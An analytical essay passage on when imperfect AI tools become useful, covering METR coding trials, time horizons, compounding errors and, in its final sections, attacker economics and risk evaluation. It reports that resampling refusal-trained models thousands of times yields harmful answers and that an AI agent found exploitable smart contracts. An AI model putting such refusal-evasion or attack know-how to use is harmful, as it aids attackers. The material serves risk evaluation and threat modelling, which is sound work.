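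This looks much more like a break in the trend than the ImageNet result. Failures fell by a fifth in the first four years and by a factor of 20 in the next four. At the earlier rate, a 20-fold reduction would have taken more than 50 years. Again there are only two data points before the change, and the change may have been gradual within the four years. But it does show a delay between a research result and a product, because two years after AlexNet, software companies had barely begun to benefit from the new method.

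The sudden improvement in face recognition mattered more for some uses than for others. A police examiner who checks the software's suggestions by eye would have found 960 of every 1,000 people in the database in 2014 and 998 in 2018. That gain was useful, but the tool was already worth having, and American police forces were using it before 2014. An unattended system that has to recognise nearly every traveller gains much more from the same improvement. By May 2020, according to the US Government Accountability Office, border officials and airlines had installed face recognition for departing passengers at 27 airports. Budgets and legal requirements also affected that number, so it does not establish when the software became accurate enough.

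### Coding assistants

In programming, researchers have tested usefulness more directly by measuring how long the same kind of work takes with and without AI. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source software, rose quickly. Anthropic reported 49% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, 62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

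*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR with AI tools from February to June 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with the two Sonnet models. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in large, mature projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI.

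Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of almost 40%. In fact, AI slowed the developers down. They were free to leave it switched off, so they could have avoided the delay if they had judged correctly when it helped. Instead they kept using it, like the people who kept correcting hopeless speech transcripts.

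The details match the terms of the break-even inequality. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. Their alternative, working without AI, was also unusually good because they knew the projects so well, and they lost more time on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues mention early evidence that AI agents working alone could often write the core of a solution for these projects but left out tests or documentation, or broke formatting rules.

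Other programmers were probably past the threshold by then. Becker and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with artificial tasks, in which AI made people 21% and 56% faster. In the experiment with the 56% speedup, developers built a very basic web server, a task that had probably appeared many times in the models' training data.

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones.

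| Developers | Tools | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | early 2025 | 19% more | 2% to 39% more |
| 10 of the same people | late 2025 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new recruits | late 2025 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

The uncertainty ranges for both later results include zero, so on their own they don't prove that AI saved any time. The change from the first row to the second is better supported. If the two estimates were independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 2% of the time. However, they are not fully independent, and six of the original developers are missing from the second estimate.

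Another reason METR considers the new data unreliable is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they held back some tasks. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

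When developers withhold tasks from an experiment, the results can miss most of AI's benefit. One developer avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Suppose a developer has one such task and nine others that take two hours with or without AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer withholds the 20-hour task, the experiment measures no saving. METR therefore thinks the true gain was probably larger than its estimates, but calls the data only very weak evidence of how much larger.

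When people refuse to work without AI, it shows that they believe it helps. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people in a trial were wrong about how much it helped by about 40 percentage points, but it would be a mistake to dismiss it.

 It would be a mistake because a developer can hardly be wrong about the difference between two hours and 20.

The newest evidence consists mostly of self-reports. In a survey that METR (2026) ran from February to April 2026, 349 technical workers estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. They put the gain in speed at three times. Asked the same question about value at different dates, they answered 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027, a steady rise. METR's own staff, who know how badly people judged such gains in the first trial, gave the lowest estimates. Seven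 people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

In a separate analysis of transcripts from seven of its staff, METR (2026) estimated that tasks done with the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026 would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without it. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit because people give the agent the tasks that suit it best.

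Gains for whole organisations look smaller. DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' productivity, found that the number of finished code changes rose by only 10–15% between November 2024 and February 2026. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data on 22,000 developers from another vendor, Faros AI. Individual gains persisted, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per change all grew several times faster. Some of the work of checking and repairing code had apparently moved from the person who used the AI to colleagues and customers.

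Steadily improving tools most likely passed the usability threshold for experienced open-source developers during 2025, in a change that took a year at most. New products contributed, since agents that work through a task alone spread during the same months. The trials are too imprecise to show whether the change took weeks or most of the year. Tools had passed the threshold earlier for programmers with easier tasks.

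### Whether the famous cases are typical

People remember AlexNet and the new Google Translate because they seemed sudden, so a list of such cases will exaggerate how often sudden change happens. A wider survey of technologies helps only if its cases were not also chosen because they seemed sudden.

Drawing on several years of research at AI Impacts, Korzekwa (2022) writes in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* that the first version of a technology almost always has little practical value. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable took a day to send a short message and failed after three weeks. Improvement then tends to speed up. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years until 1945, but every six months for more than 15 years after the invention of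 the laser in 1960. Surgeons used lasers successfully on eyes within 18 months of that invention.

This pattern would make quick crossings fairly common, because a technology often passes its first users' threshold while it is improving fastest. Korzekwa also gives exceptions. The first nuclear weapon was usable at once, and computer hardware improved smoothly through several changes in the underlying technology. Many apparent jumps turned out to be smaller than they looked, because less famous advances had come shortly before them.

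However, Korzekwa's sample has the same weakness as the famous cases. Most of the technologies are in it because someone had suggested them as possible jumps. Korzekwa estimates about a 50% chance that at least one of the patterns is mostly wrong.

AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in nearly 40 technological trends. About a third of the trends contained at least one clear jump worth more than 100 years of earlier progress, and about half contained a jump of some kind, including smaller and less certain ones. These shares are better read as upper limits, because the researchers looked for trends likely to contain jumps. Large jumps occurred roughly once per thousand years of data.

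Such a count also leaves out technologies that became useful without any jump. Steamships took about 50 years to double their crossing speed, and during that time they became faster than the fastest sailing ships.

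## How small gains per step add up to finished work

Typists and translators can tolerate errors because they can correct the mistakes and keep the rest. Other work is worth little until every part is right. A program with one broken function may not run, and a proof with one false step is invalid. In such work, steady improvement on individual steps can lead to a sudden increase in how often a system completes the whole task.

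### Thirty-two steps in a row

Suppose a task has n steps and a model gets each one right with probability p. If the steps are independent and any mistake ruins the task, the model's full success rate is

P(whole task) = p^n

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes a 32-step task 3% of the time. At 95% per step it finishes 19% of the time, at 98% it's 52%, and at 99% it's 72%. Raising per-step accuracy by a tenth, from 90% to 99%, multiplies the number of finished tasks by 21.

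The table follows an imaginary series of models that gain three percentage points per step every year.

| Year | Success per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 83% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 86% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 89% | 2% |
| 4 | 92% | 7% |
| 5 | 95% | 19% |
| 6 | 98% | 52% |

The success rate per step rises in a straight line, but the share of tasks finished stays low for four years, then rises from 7% to 52% in the next two. When each step succeeds 80% of the time, raising that rate by one percentage point adds 0.04 points to the success rate of the whole task, compared with about 20 points when each step succeeds 98% of the time.

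The same arithmetic gives the longest task a model can finish at a required success rate s. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, write this length as

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 7 steps. At 99% per step, it can manage 69 steps with the same chance of success, and at 99.9% it can manage 693. On a benchmark of short questions, the move from 99% to 99.9% would look like a small, late improvement, but it makes the longest feasible task ten times as long. When the per-step success rate p is close to 1, the longest feasible task H is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p) steps, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

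### Mistakes that cause more mistakes

The formula assumes that the chance of success at each step stays constant throughout a task and that the model never repairs a mistake. To see what happens in practice, Sinha and colleagues devised a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge, so that only its length could make it hard. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number, then showed it one word at a time and had it keep a running total of the numbers.

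All but the two smallest of the seven models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 steps in more than half of its attempts. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per step would complete 68 steps without a mistake more than half the time, so accuracy must have fallen as the task went on.

Accuracy fell partly because the text the model had to keep track of grew longer, and partly because of the model's own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues showed the effect of mistakes by replacing the model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones and measuring accuracy at step 100. The more of the earlier answers were wrong, the more often the model got the next step wrong. When all the earlier answers were right, the largest models stayed almost perfect for 100 steps, but they too got worse when some were wrong. The researchers suggest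 that a model trained to continue a text in the most likely way will tend to follow a series of errors with another error.

The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that write out their reasoning before answering, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reasoning also let models do far more in one go. When asked to add up as many numbers as they could with at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the steps were independent, those lengths would correspond to per-step accuracies of 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%. GPT-5 would then be less than a fifth of a percentage point more accurate per step than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its tasks were 18 times as long.

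These models are from 2025, and adding numbers has little in common with messy real work. The experiment also counts every mistake as final, whereas an agent (a model that works through a task using tools such as a command line) can often fix its mistakes.

### Repaired, spoiled and repeated mistakes

Suppose an agent notices and repairs a share r of its mistakes. Its success per step rises to

p + (1 − p) × r

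An agent that gets 90% of steps right on the first try finishes 3% of 32-step tasks if it never repairs its mistakes. If it repairs half of them, it gets 95% of steps right and finishes 19% of the tasks. If it repairs four in five, it finishes 52%, and if it repairs nine in ten, 72%. An agent that learns to catch its own mistakes can therefore move through the whole steep part of the curve without getting better at first attempts.

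Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) report some evidence of this kind of progress in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They read transcripts of 31 failed attempts by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by a newer model. They found the newer model much better at adapting after a mistake, whereas the older one tended to repeat actions that had already failed. Agents still struggled without clear feedback on whether they were on the right track.

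Checking can also do harm. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that a prompt to reconsider can lead a model to abandon a correct answer. A fair test of self-correction therefore has to count both spoiled and repaired answers. Suppose the agent that gets 90% of steps right repairs half of its mistakes but spoils 5% of its correct steps. Its success rate per step is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 90.5%. It finishes about 4% of 32-step tasks, compared with 19% if it spoiled no correct steps and 3% if it did no checking.

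Some mistakes happen on every attempt. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across METR's data more generally, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent.

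When an agent's average success rate is 50%, its rate on individual tasks is therefore often well above or below that. Someone who can keep trying, such as an attacker, gains less from this agent than the average suggests. But METR makes only six attempts per task, and an agent with a true success rate of 10% would fail all six more than half the time, so an agent that failed every attempt at a task could easily be able to complete it occasionally.

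### METR's time horizons

Real tasks rarely divide into a countable number of equal steps, so METR measures length by how long a skilled person needs. It pays professionals to do most of the tasks, averages the times of those who succeed, and runs AI agents on the same tasks. For each agent it then fits a curve for the chance of success on a task of length t:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it has a one-half chance of success. The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are for people. When an agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds at a two-hour task, it usually finishes in much less than two hours.

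Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizon grew at almost the same rate but was four to six times shorter.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. This is the p^n model with minutes in place of steps, and it gives

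S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The horizon then behaves like a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh, the 99% horizon a seventieth, and the 99.9% horizon roughly a seven-hundredth. Ord calculates that if the horizon doubles every seven months, agents reach a given task length at 80% reliability about one year after they reach it at 50%, and at 99% about four years after.

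The same curve shows how quickly a single task becomes feasible. When an agent's horizon is a quarter of the task's length, the agent succeeds 6% of the time. Three doublings later, which takes 21 months at seven months per doubling, the horizon is twice the task's length and the success rate is 71%. METR's curve is less steep, and with β = 1 the same three doublings raise the success rate from 20% to 67%.

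### Whether the failure rate is constant

The early evidence for a constant rate was mixed. Kwa and colleagues estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which is below the 0.32 that Ord's model predicts. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites METR's March 2026 figures for the same model, about 55 and 20 minutes, which give a ratio of 0.36, above Ord's prediction.

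Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how the risk of failure changes over time:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

The parameter λ sets the time scale. If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant, as Ord had assumed. If κ is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, and an agent that gets through the early part will probably finish. Hamilton estimated that κ was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest, and about 0.37 for humans. In February 2026, Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew his assumption of a constant rate.

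The choice of curve makes a very large difference at high reliability. The table compares three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

| Required success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's curve with β = 1 | Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.9 hours | 10 hours | 6 hours |
| 90% | 6.1 hours | 4.4 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 24 minutes | 2 minutes |

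Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's curve for another seven, so the data give no reason to prefer either. Ord calls horizons at 99% reliability "deeply uncertain". METR does not report these horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The failure rate may also only appear to fall. If half of all tasks carried a constant 50% chance of failure per hour and the other half a constant 5% chance, an agent would succeed on 72.5% of one-hour tasks, 57.6% of two-hour tasks and 49.1% of three-hour tasks. Treated as a single curve, these figures imply a failure rate of 27.5% in the first hour, 20.5% in the second and 14.8% in the third. The rate seems to fall only because most successes on longer tasks come from the easy half. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025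 footnote, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve of METR's kind can never rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

Zhao also looks at repeated attempts. If the failure rate is constant within each task, succeeding twice at a one-hour task should be as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task. In the imaginary example, both have a probability of 57.6%. In METR's older dataset, succeeding twice was easier than that for all five of the strongest models, and typically about as hard as succeeding once at a task 1.3 times as long. Such close agreement between attempts means that the agent either nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails at a given task, which would fit a failure rate that rises during a task.

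The result would fit equally well if a task that takes people twice as long were more than twice as hard for an AI. It also disappears in the newer dataset for each of the ten strongest models when Zhao keeps only the tasks that METR timed with people, and the calculation needs assumptions that the data cannot confirm. Neither dataset gives evidence of a falling rate. Until someone tests agents on the same task at several lengths, the constant rate remains a reasonable rule of thumb for moderate reliability, and nobody has a trustworthy figure for 99% reliability.

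### The latest horizons

By May 2026 the best models had exceeded the test's range, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Its suite contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest.

In November, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, the success rate on a given task under Ord's original model would rise from 6% to 71% in 11 months instead of 21.

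The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its own analysis, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

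A tenfold increase in the horizon can also reflect different amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian find that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, and that difficulty rises steeply with length after that. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with little improvement in skill, but going from 30 minutes to five hours would take much more. Someone watching only the horizon might overestimate the progress in the first case.

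METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They come with complete instructions, and in most cases a program can check the result. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own research. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may come from the extrapolation, since Naam does not compare the companies' figures with horizons METR measured directly. Even so, a gap this large is hard to explain unless test tasks differ greatly from real ones.

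### The weakest link

So far every step has been equally hard. In many projects a model does most parts well and one part badly, and then improvement in the good parts hardly matters. The economist Michael Kremer described production of this kind in 1993 and named the model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In simplified form, the expected value of a project is

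Y = V × q1 × q2 × … × qn

where V is the value of a finished project and each q is the chance that one component works. A small improvement in one component adds V times the product of all the others. The better the others already are, the more the last one is worth. The economist David Autor, whom *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes, applies this to automation: when machines make some steps more reliable, the human steps that remain become more valuable.

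Consider a project with ten components.

| Nine components | Tenth component | Average of all ten | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 81.5% | 2% |
| 99% | 5% | 89.6% | 5% |
| 99% | 95% | 98.6% | 87% |

Suppose a task has ten components and a model becomes good enough at them one at a time. Its average score across the components rises by about the same amount with each improvement, but nearly all of the benefit comes with the last one. A person who can supply the tenth component gets that benefit earlier, as soon as the model is good enough at the other nine.

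AI research may now be at the middle stage. In METR's November update, models did well on tasks with checkable results but poorly on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If a research project needs both good code and good judgment, better coding alone will not let models complete it without people. Better judgment would then have a much larger effect than the same improvement a few years ago, when the code was also poor.

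In practice, people and AI divide the steps between them, and this creates another threshold. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models a firm that assigns each step to a person, to a person with AI, or to an unbroken chain of steps that AI carries out. In this model, the firm can benefit from giving AI a step that people do better, because that step joins two others into one chain.

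Suppose, with invented numbers, that a job has three steps and AI does the first and last well. A person needs 10 minutes to check each unbroken stretch of AI work and 10 minutes to do the middle step. If the person does the middle step, they spend 30 minutes in total, because there are two stretches to check. If AI does all three steps, the person makes only one check but has to repair the middle step. As long as the repair takes more than 20 minutes, the person should do the middle step, and any progress AI makes on it saves no time. Once the repair takes less than 20 minutes, AI should do the whole job, even if the person could do the middle step faster than they can repair it.

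Demirer and colleagues conclude that the returns to better AI can follow a J-shaped curve instead of rising steadily. Existing patterns of automation fit their model, since AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighboring steps.

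## When an unreliable tool is useful to an attacker

Typists, translators and programmers need most of a tool's output to be right, because they lose time to each mistake. Someone who means harm may need only one success and may be able to discard the failures, so their usability threshold can be far lower than an ordinary user's. The threshold can also be far higher if a failed attempt alerts the police, uses up scarce materials or injures the attacker.

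### The attacker's break-even

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) gives the attacker's expected payoff from one attempt as

p × V − C

where p is the chance of success, V the value of what the attacker gains and C the cost of the attack. Spending more on each attempt does not always pay, because p may rise too slowly to cover the extra cost.

C combines costs that differ greatly between tasks. To separate them, let

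- c be the cost of making one attempt,
- v the cost of checking whether it worked,
- f the extra cost of a failure, such as detection, lost materials or injury,
- m the number of successes the attacker needs.

An attacker who keeps trying needs 1/p attempts on average for each success. Every attempt costs c + v, and the share that fails, 1 − p, costs f as well. The expected total is therefore

m × [c + v + (1 − p) × f] / p

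If an attacker needs only one success, and checks and failures cost nothing, the expected cost of a success is c/p, where c is the cost per attempt and p is the success rate. At $1 per attempt and a 1% success rate, that is $100. If each failure costs another $1,000, the expected cost rises to $99,100. If a success is worth $1,000 and the attacker has no other way to get it, the tool breaks even at a success rate of 0.1% when failures are free and about 50% when each one costs $1,000.

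An experiment from late 2025 came close to this kind of break-even. Working in an isolated environment, GPT-5 searched 2,849 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, and found two with flaws that a thief could exploit. Few ordinary users would keep a tool that succeeded 0.07% of the time, but The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows leading AI models racking up millions* reports simulated revenue of $3,694 against a cost of about $3,476. That cost works out to $1.22 per contract and $1,738 per success. Two successes are too few to establish a dependable profit, and the cost does not include the researchers' own work. Schneier (2025), in *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*, quotes the researchers' conclusion that profitable autonomous attacks are technically feasible.

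### Repeated attempts

If attempts are independent, the chance that k of them all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance and 300 give 95%.

The same formula shows that a short test can rule out little. A tester who tries the task 20 times at p = 1% will see no successes 82% of the time. Twenty failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 14%. To rule out a rate of 1%, the tester needs about 300 straight failures.

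*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how much repeated attempts raise a model's success rate. A DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of a set of real software problems with one attempt each. With 250 attempts per problem, it solved 56% at least once, while the best system of the time solved 43% in a single attempt. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model also solved more problems for less money than single attempts with the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet (29.6% for $10.80 in total, compared with 26.7% for $51).

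### Attempts that fail together

These results fall well short of the formula. If every software problem had the same 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, ten attempts would have solved 82% of them and 250 would have solved virtually all. The gap was larger for Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on competitive programming problems. It solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000, where the formula gives 86%. Models from the Pythia family solved none of these problems even with 10,000 attempts.

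Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain the gap in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They found that the formula describes each problem well, but that models have almost no chance of solving some problems in a single attempt. Repeated attempts quickly solve the easier problems and then make slow progress on the rest, so an average success rate is a poor guide to how many problems more attempts will solve.

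Suppose two tools have an average success rate of 1% across 50 kinds of target. The first succeeds 1% of the time on every kind, while the second succeeds half the time on one kind and never on the other 49. If an attacker makes 100 attempts on one target of a randomly chosen kind, the first tool gives a 63% chance of at least one success and the second only 2%. If the attacker instead tries 100 random targets once each, both tools give 63%. The average rate is therefore enough to predict the chance of success for a thief who will take money from anyone, but not for an attacker with a particular victim in mind.

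Attempts also fail together when they share a flaw, such as a false belief, a missing skill or a contaminated batch of material. In the extreme case, a hundred attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) shows that correlation between attempts can by itself produce the slow improvement researchers see as attempts are added. When METR repeated a task, the attempts usually either all succeeded or all failed, which also suggests that attempts are correlated.

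### Fast and slow feedback

Repetition helps only if the attacker can recognise a success. Brown and colleagues also gave a small Llama model mathematics problems. It produced the right answer at least once for 82.9% of the problems in 100 attempts and for 98.4% in 10,000. But when automatic methods had to choose one answer without knowing the solution, the best success rate rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

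Suppose a check accepts a share T of right results and a share F of wrong ones. As *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows, the share of accepted results that are right is

p × T / [p × T + (1 − p) × F]

Suppose 1% of a tool's results are right and a check accepts all of them. If the check also accepts one wrong result in 1,000, 91% of the accepted results are right. That share falls to 50% if it accepts one wrong result in 100, and to 9% if it accepts one in ten. An attacker whose tool rarely succeeds therefore needs a check that very rarely accepts wrong results. More attempts don't raise the share, because they add right and wrong results in the same proportion. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) finds this limit even in programming, where automatic tests sometimes pass faulty code.

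Repeating the check may not help either. In one example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, 40% of the results are right, and a single check raises the share to 56%. A majority vote over very many checks lowers it to 50%, because a wrong result that passes a single check more than half the time now always passes.

An unreliable tool is also more useful to an attacker who can check each step. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with a 50% chance of success. An attacker who learns only at the end whether everything worked needs 1,024 complete runs on average, or 10,240 steps. One who can check each step and repeat it until it works needs 20 steps on average.

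For some tasks, a computer can confirm success within seconds by running a program or checking a proof. For others, including much laboratory work, results take weeks, and a novice cannot tell which step went wrong. The novice is likely to repeat the mistake, so the attempts are not independent.

### What failures cost

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that a failed attack on a computer system does the attacker little harm unless it alerts the defenders or exposes the attacker's techniques. In other cases, one success in many attempts is not enough. An attacker with a deadline may run out of time, and one who wants to stay inside a system may have to break in again each time they are discovered.

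If each failure has a chance d of ending the whole campaign, the chance of succeeding before that happens is

p / [p + (1 − p) × d]

This formula has the same form as the one for a faulty check, so it gives the same figures. At p = 1%, the attacker's chance of success is 91% if one failure in 1,000 leads to capture, 50% if one in 100 does, and 9% if one in ten does.

The table compares two hypothetical tasks, each with a 1% chance of success per attempt. All the averages assume that the attacker makes one attempt at a time. The averages for time and cost also assume that nobody stops the attacker.

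| | Computer confirms success at once | Feedback takes weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $1 | $500 |
| Time per attempt | 1 minute | 3 weeks |
| Wrong results that look right | none | 10% |
| Failures that lead to capture | none | 1% |
| Average cost of a success | $100 | $50,000 |
| Average time to a success | under 2 hours | almost 6 years |
| Chance that an apparent success is real | 100% | 9% |
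| Chance of success before capture | 100% | 50% |

A 1% success rate may be usable on the first task and worthless on the second. Running several attempts at once would save time on the second task, but it would take more people and materials and create more opportunities for discovery. Many real tasks lie between the two. For example, an attacker can test software privately and for free on their own computer, but on a monitored network the first mistake may be detected.

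### Uplift and the attacker's alternative

Even a tool with a high success rate adds little if the attacker could do just as well without it. A tester therefore has to measure uplift against the tools the attacker already has. Those tools provide the alternative, A, in the break-even inequality.

A model's measured uplift depends on what it is compared with. Suppose 30% of novices complete a task with a model, 25% with an ordinary internet search and 5% with no help. The model adds 25 percentage points over no help but only five over internet search, which is the relevant comparison because novices already have the internet. As models spread, however, the baseline comes to include earlier models. If five successive models each add five points over the one before, none of them looks alarming, although together they add 25 points.

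*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a threat pathway as a ladder leading to a gate. Reaching the gate means that a particular harm has become feasible for a particular actor. The actor starts with some rungs in place, such as money, expertise, equipment or access, and AI can supply others. The threat depends on which rungs are still missing. A model may explain a process without providing the materials for it, or write propaganda without providing an audience that trusts the sender.

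Suppose an attack requires both knowledge, which the model can supply, and other things, which it cannot. The chance of success is then the chance that the attacker has the knowledge multiplied by the chance that they have everything else.

| Actor | Knowledge, without and with the model | Everything else | Success, without and with the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10%, 90% | 1% | 0.1%, 0.9% | 0.8 points |
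| Well-equipped group without expertise | 10%, 90% | 90% | 9%, 81% | 72 points |
| Experienced organisation | 85%, 90% | 90% | 76.5%, 81% | 4.5 points |

The group that lacks only knowledge gains by far the most. The novice's chance of success also rises ninefold, but it stays below 1%. A large number of novices can make up for their low individual chances. A thousand of them would produce eight additional successes on average, compared with 0.72 from a single well-equipped group.

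The same model can be past the usability threshold for one attacker and nearly useless to another, so CSIS recommends separate tests for novices, experts, organisations and states, each with and without the model. It also wants the tests to cover changes in speed, scale, reliability and concealment, because a model may help someone who would have succeeded anyway do more damage. CSIS thinks hacking is advancing faster than biology partly because it takes place entirely on computers and relies on skills that are easy to check.

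The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls mapping actors and their pathways "threat modelling" in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), and reports that several companies already do it. The value of testing one bottleneck depends on whether the experts have identified it correctly. If they choose a skill that attackers can easily buy or do without, a high score is little evidence of uplift, and a low score is no reason for reassurance.

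### Predicting rare outputs

Developers face the repeated-attempt problem on a much larger scale. They may test a model on a few thousand requests and then release it to users who send billions. A dangerous answer that never appeared in testing may appear many times after release.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such answers from small tests. They had a language model write many different requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, and for each request they measured the probability, p, of a particular harmful answer. If n users each send one request, the chance of at least one such answer is

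1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × … × (1 − pn)

Most of the risk usually comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and a small test may contain none of the worst. Jones and colleagues therefore converted each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the share S of requests that exceed a given score roughly follows

log S = aψ + b

They fitted this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to the rarer requests that a larger deployment would contain.

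Among misuse forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. Across all test and deployment sizes, 72% were. The average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler statistical method. If the 72% and the average cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one, and underestimates give false reassurance. Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful answer, made from 1,000 requests, were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

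These errors are large, but a test that produces no harmful answers provides no estimate. A more serious limitation is that Jones and colleagues drew the test and deployment requests from the same pool, while real attackers change their requests when the first ones fail.

The same request can also produce different answers on different attempts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 313 harmful requests on five models whose developers had trained them to refuse. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when each was asked once, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when each was asked 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and a harmful answer is not necessarily correct or useful. An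 attacker who cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one gains much less than these percentages suggest.

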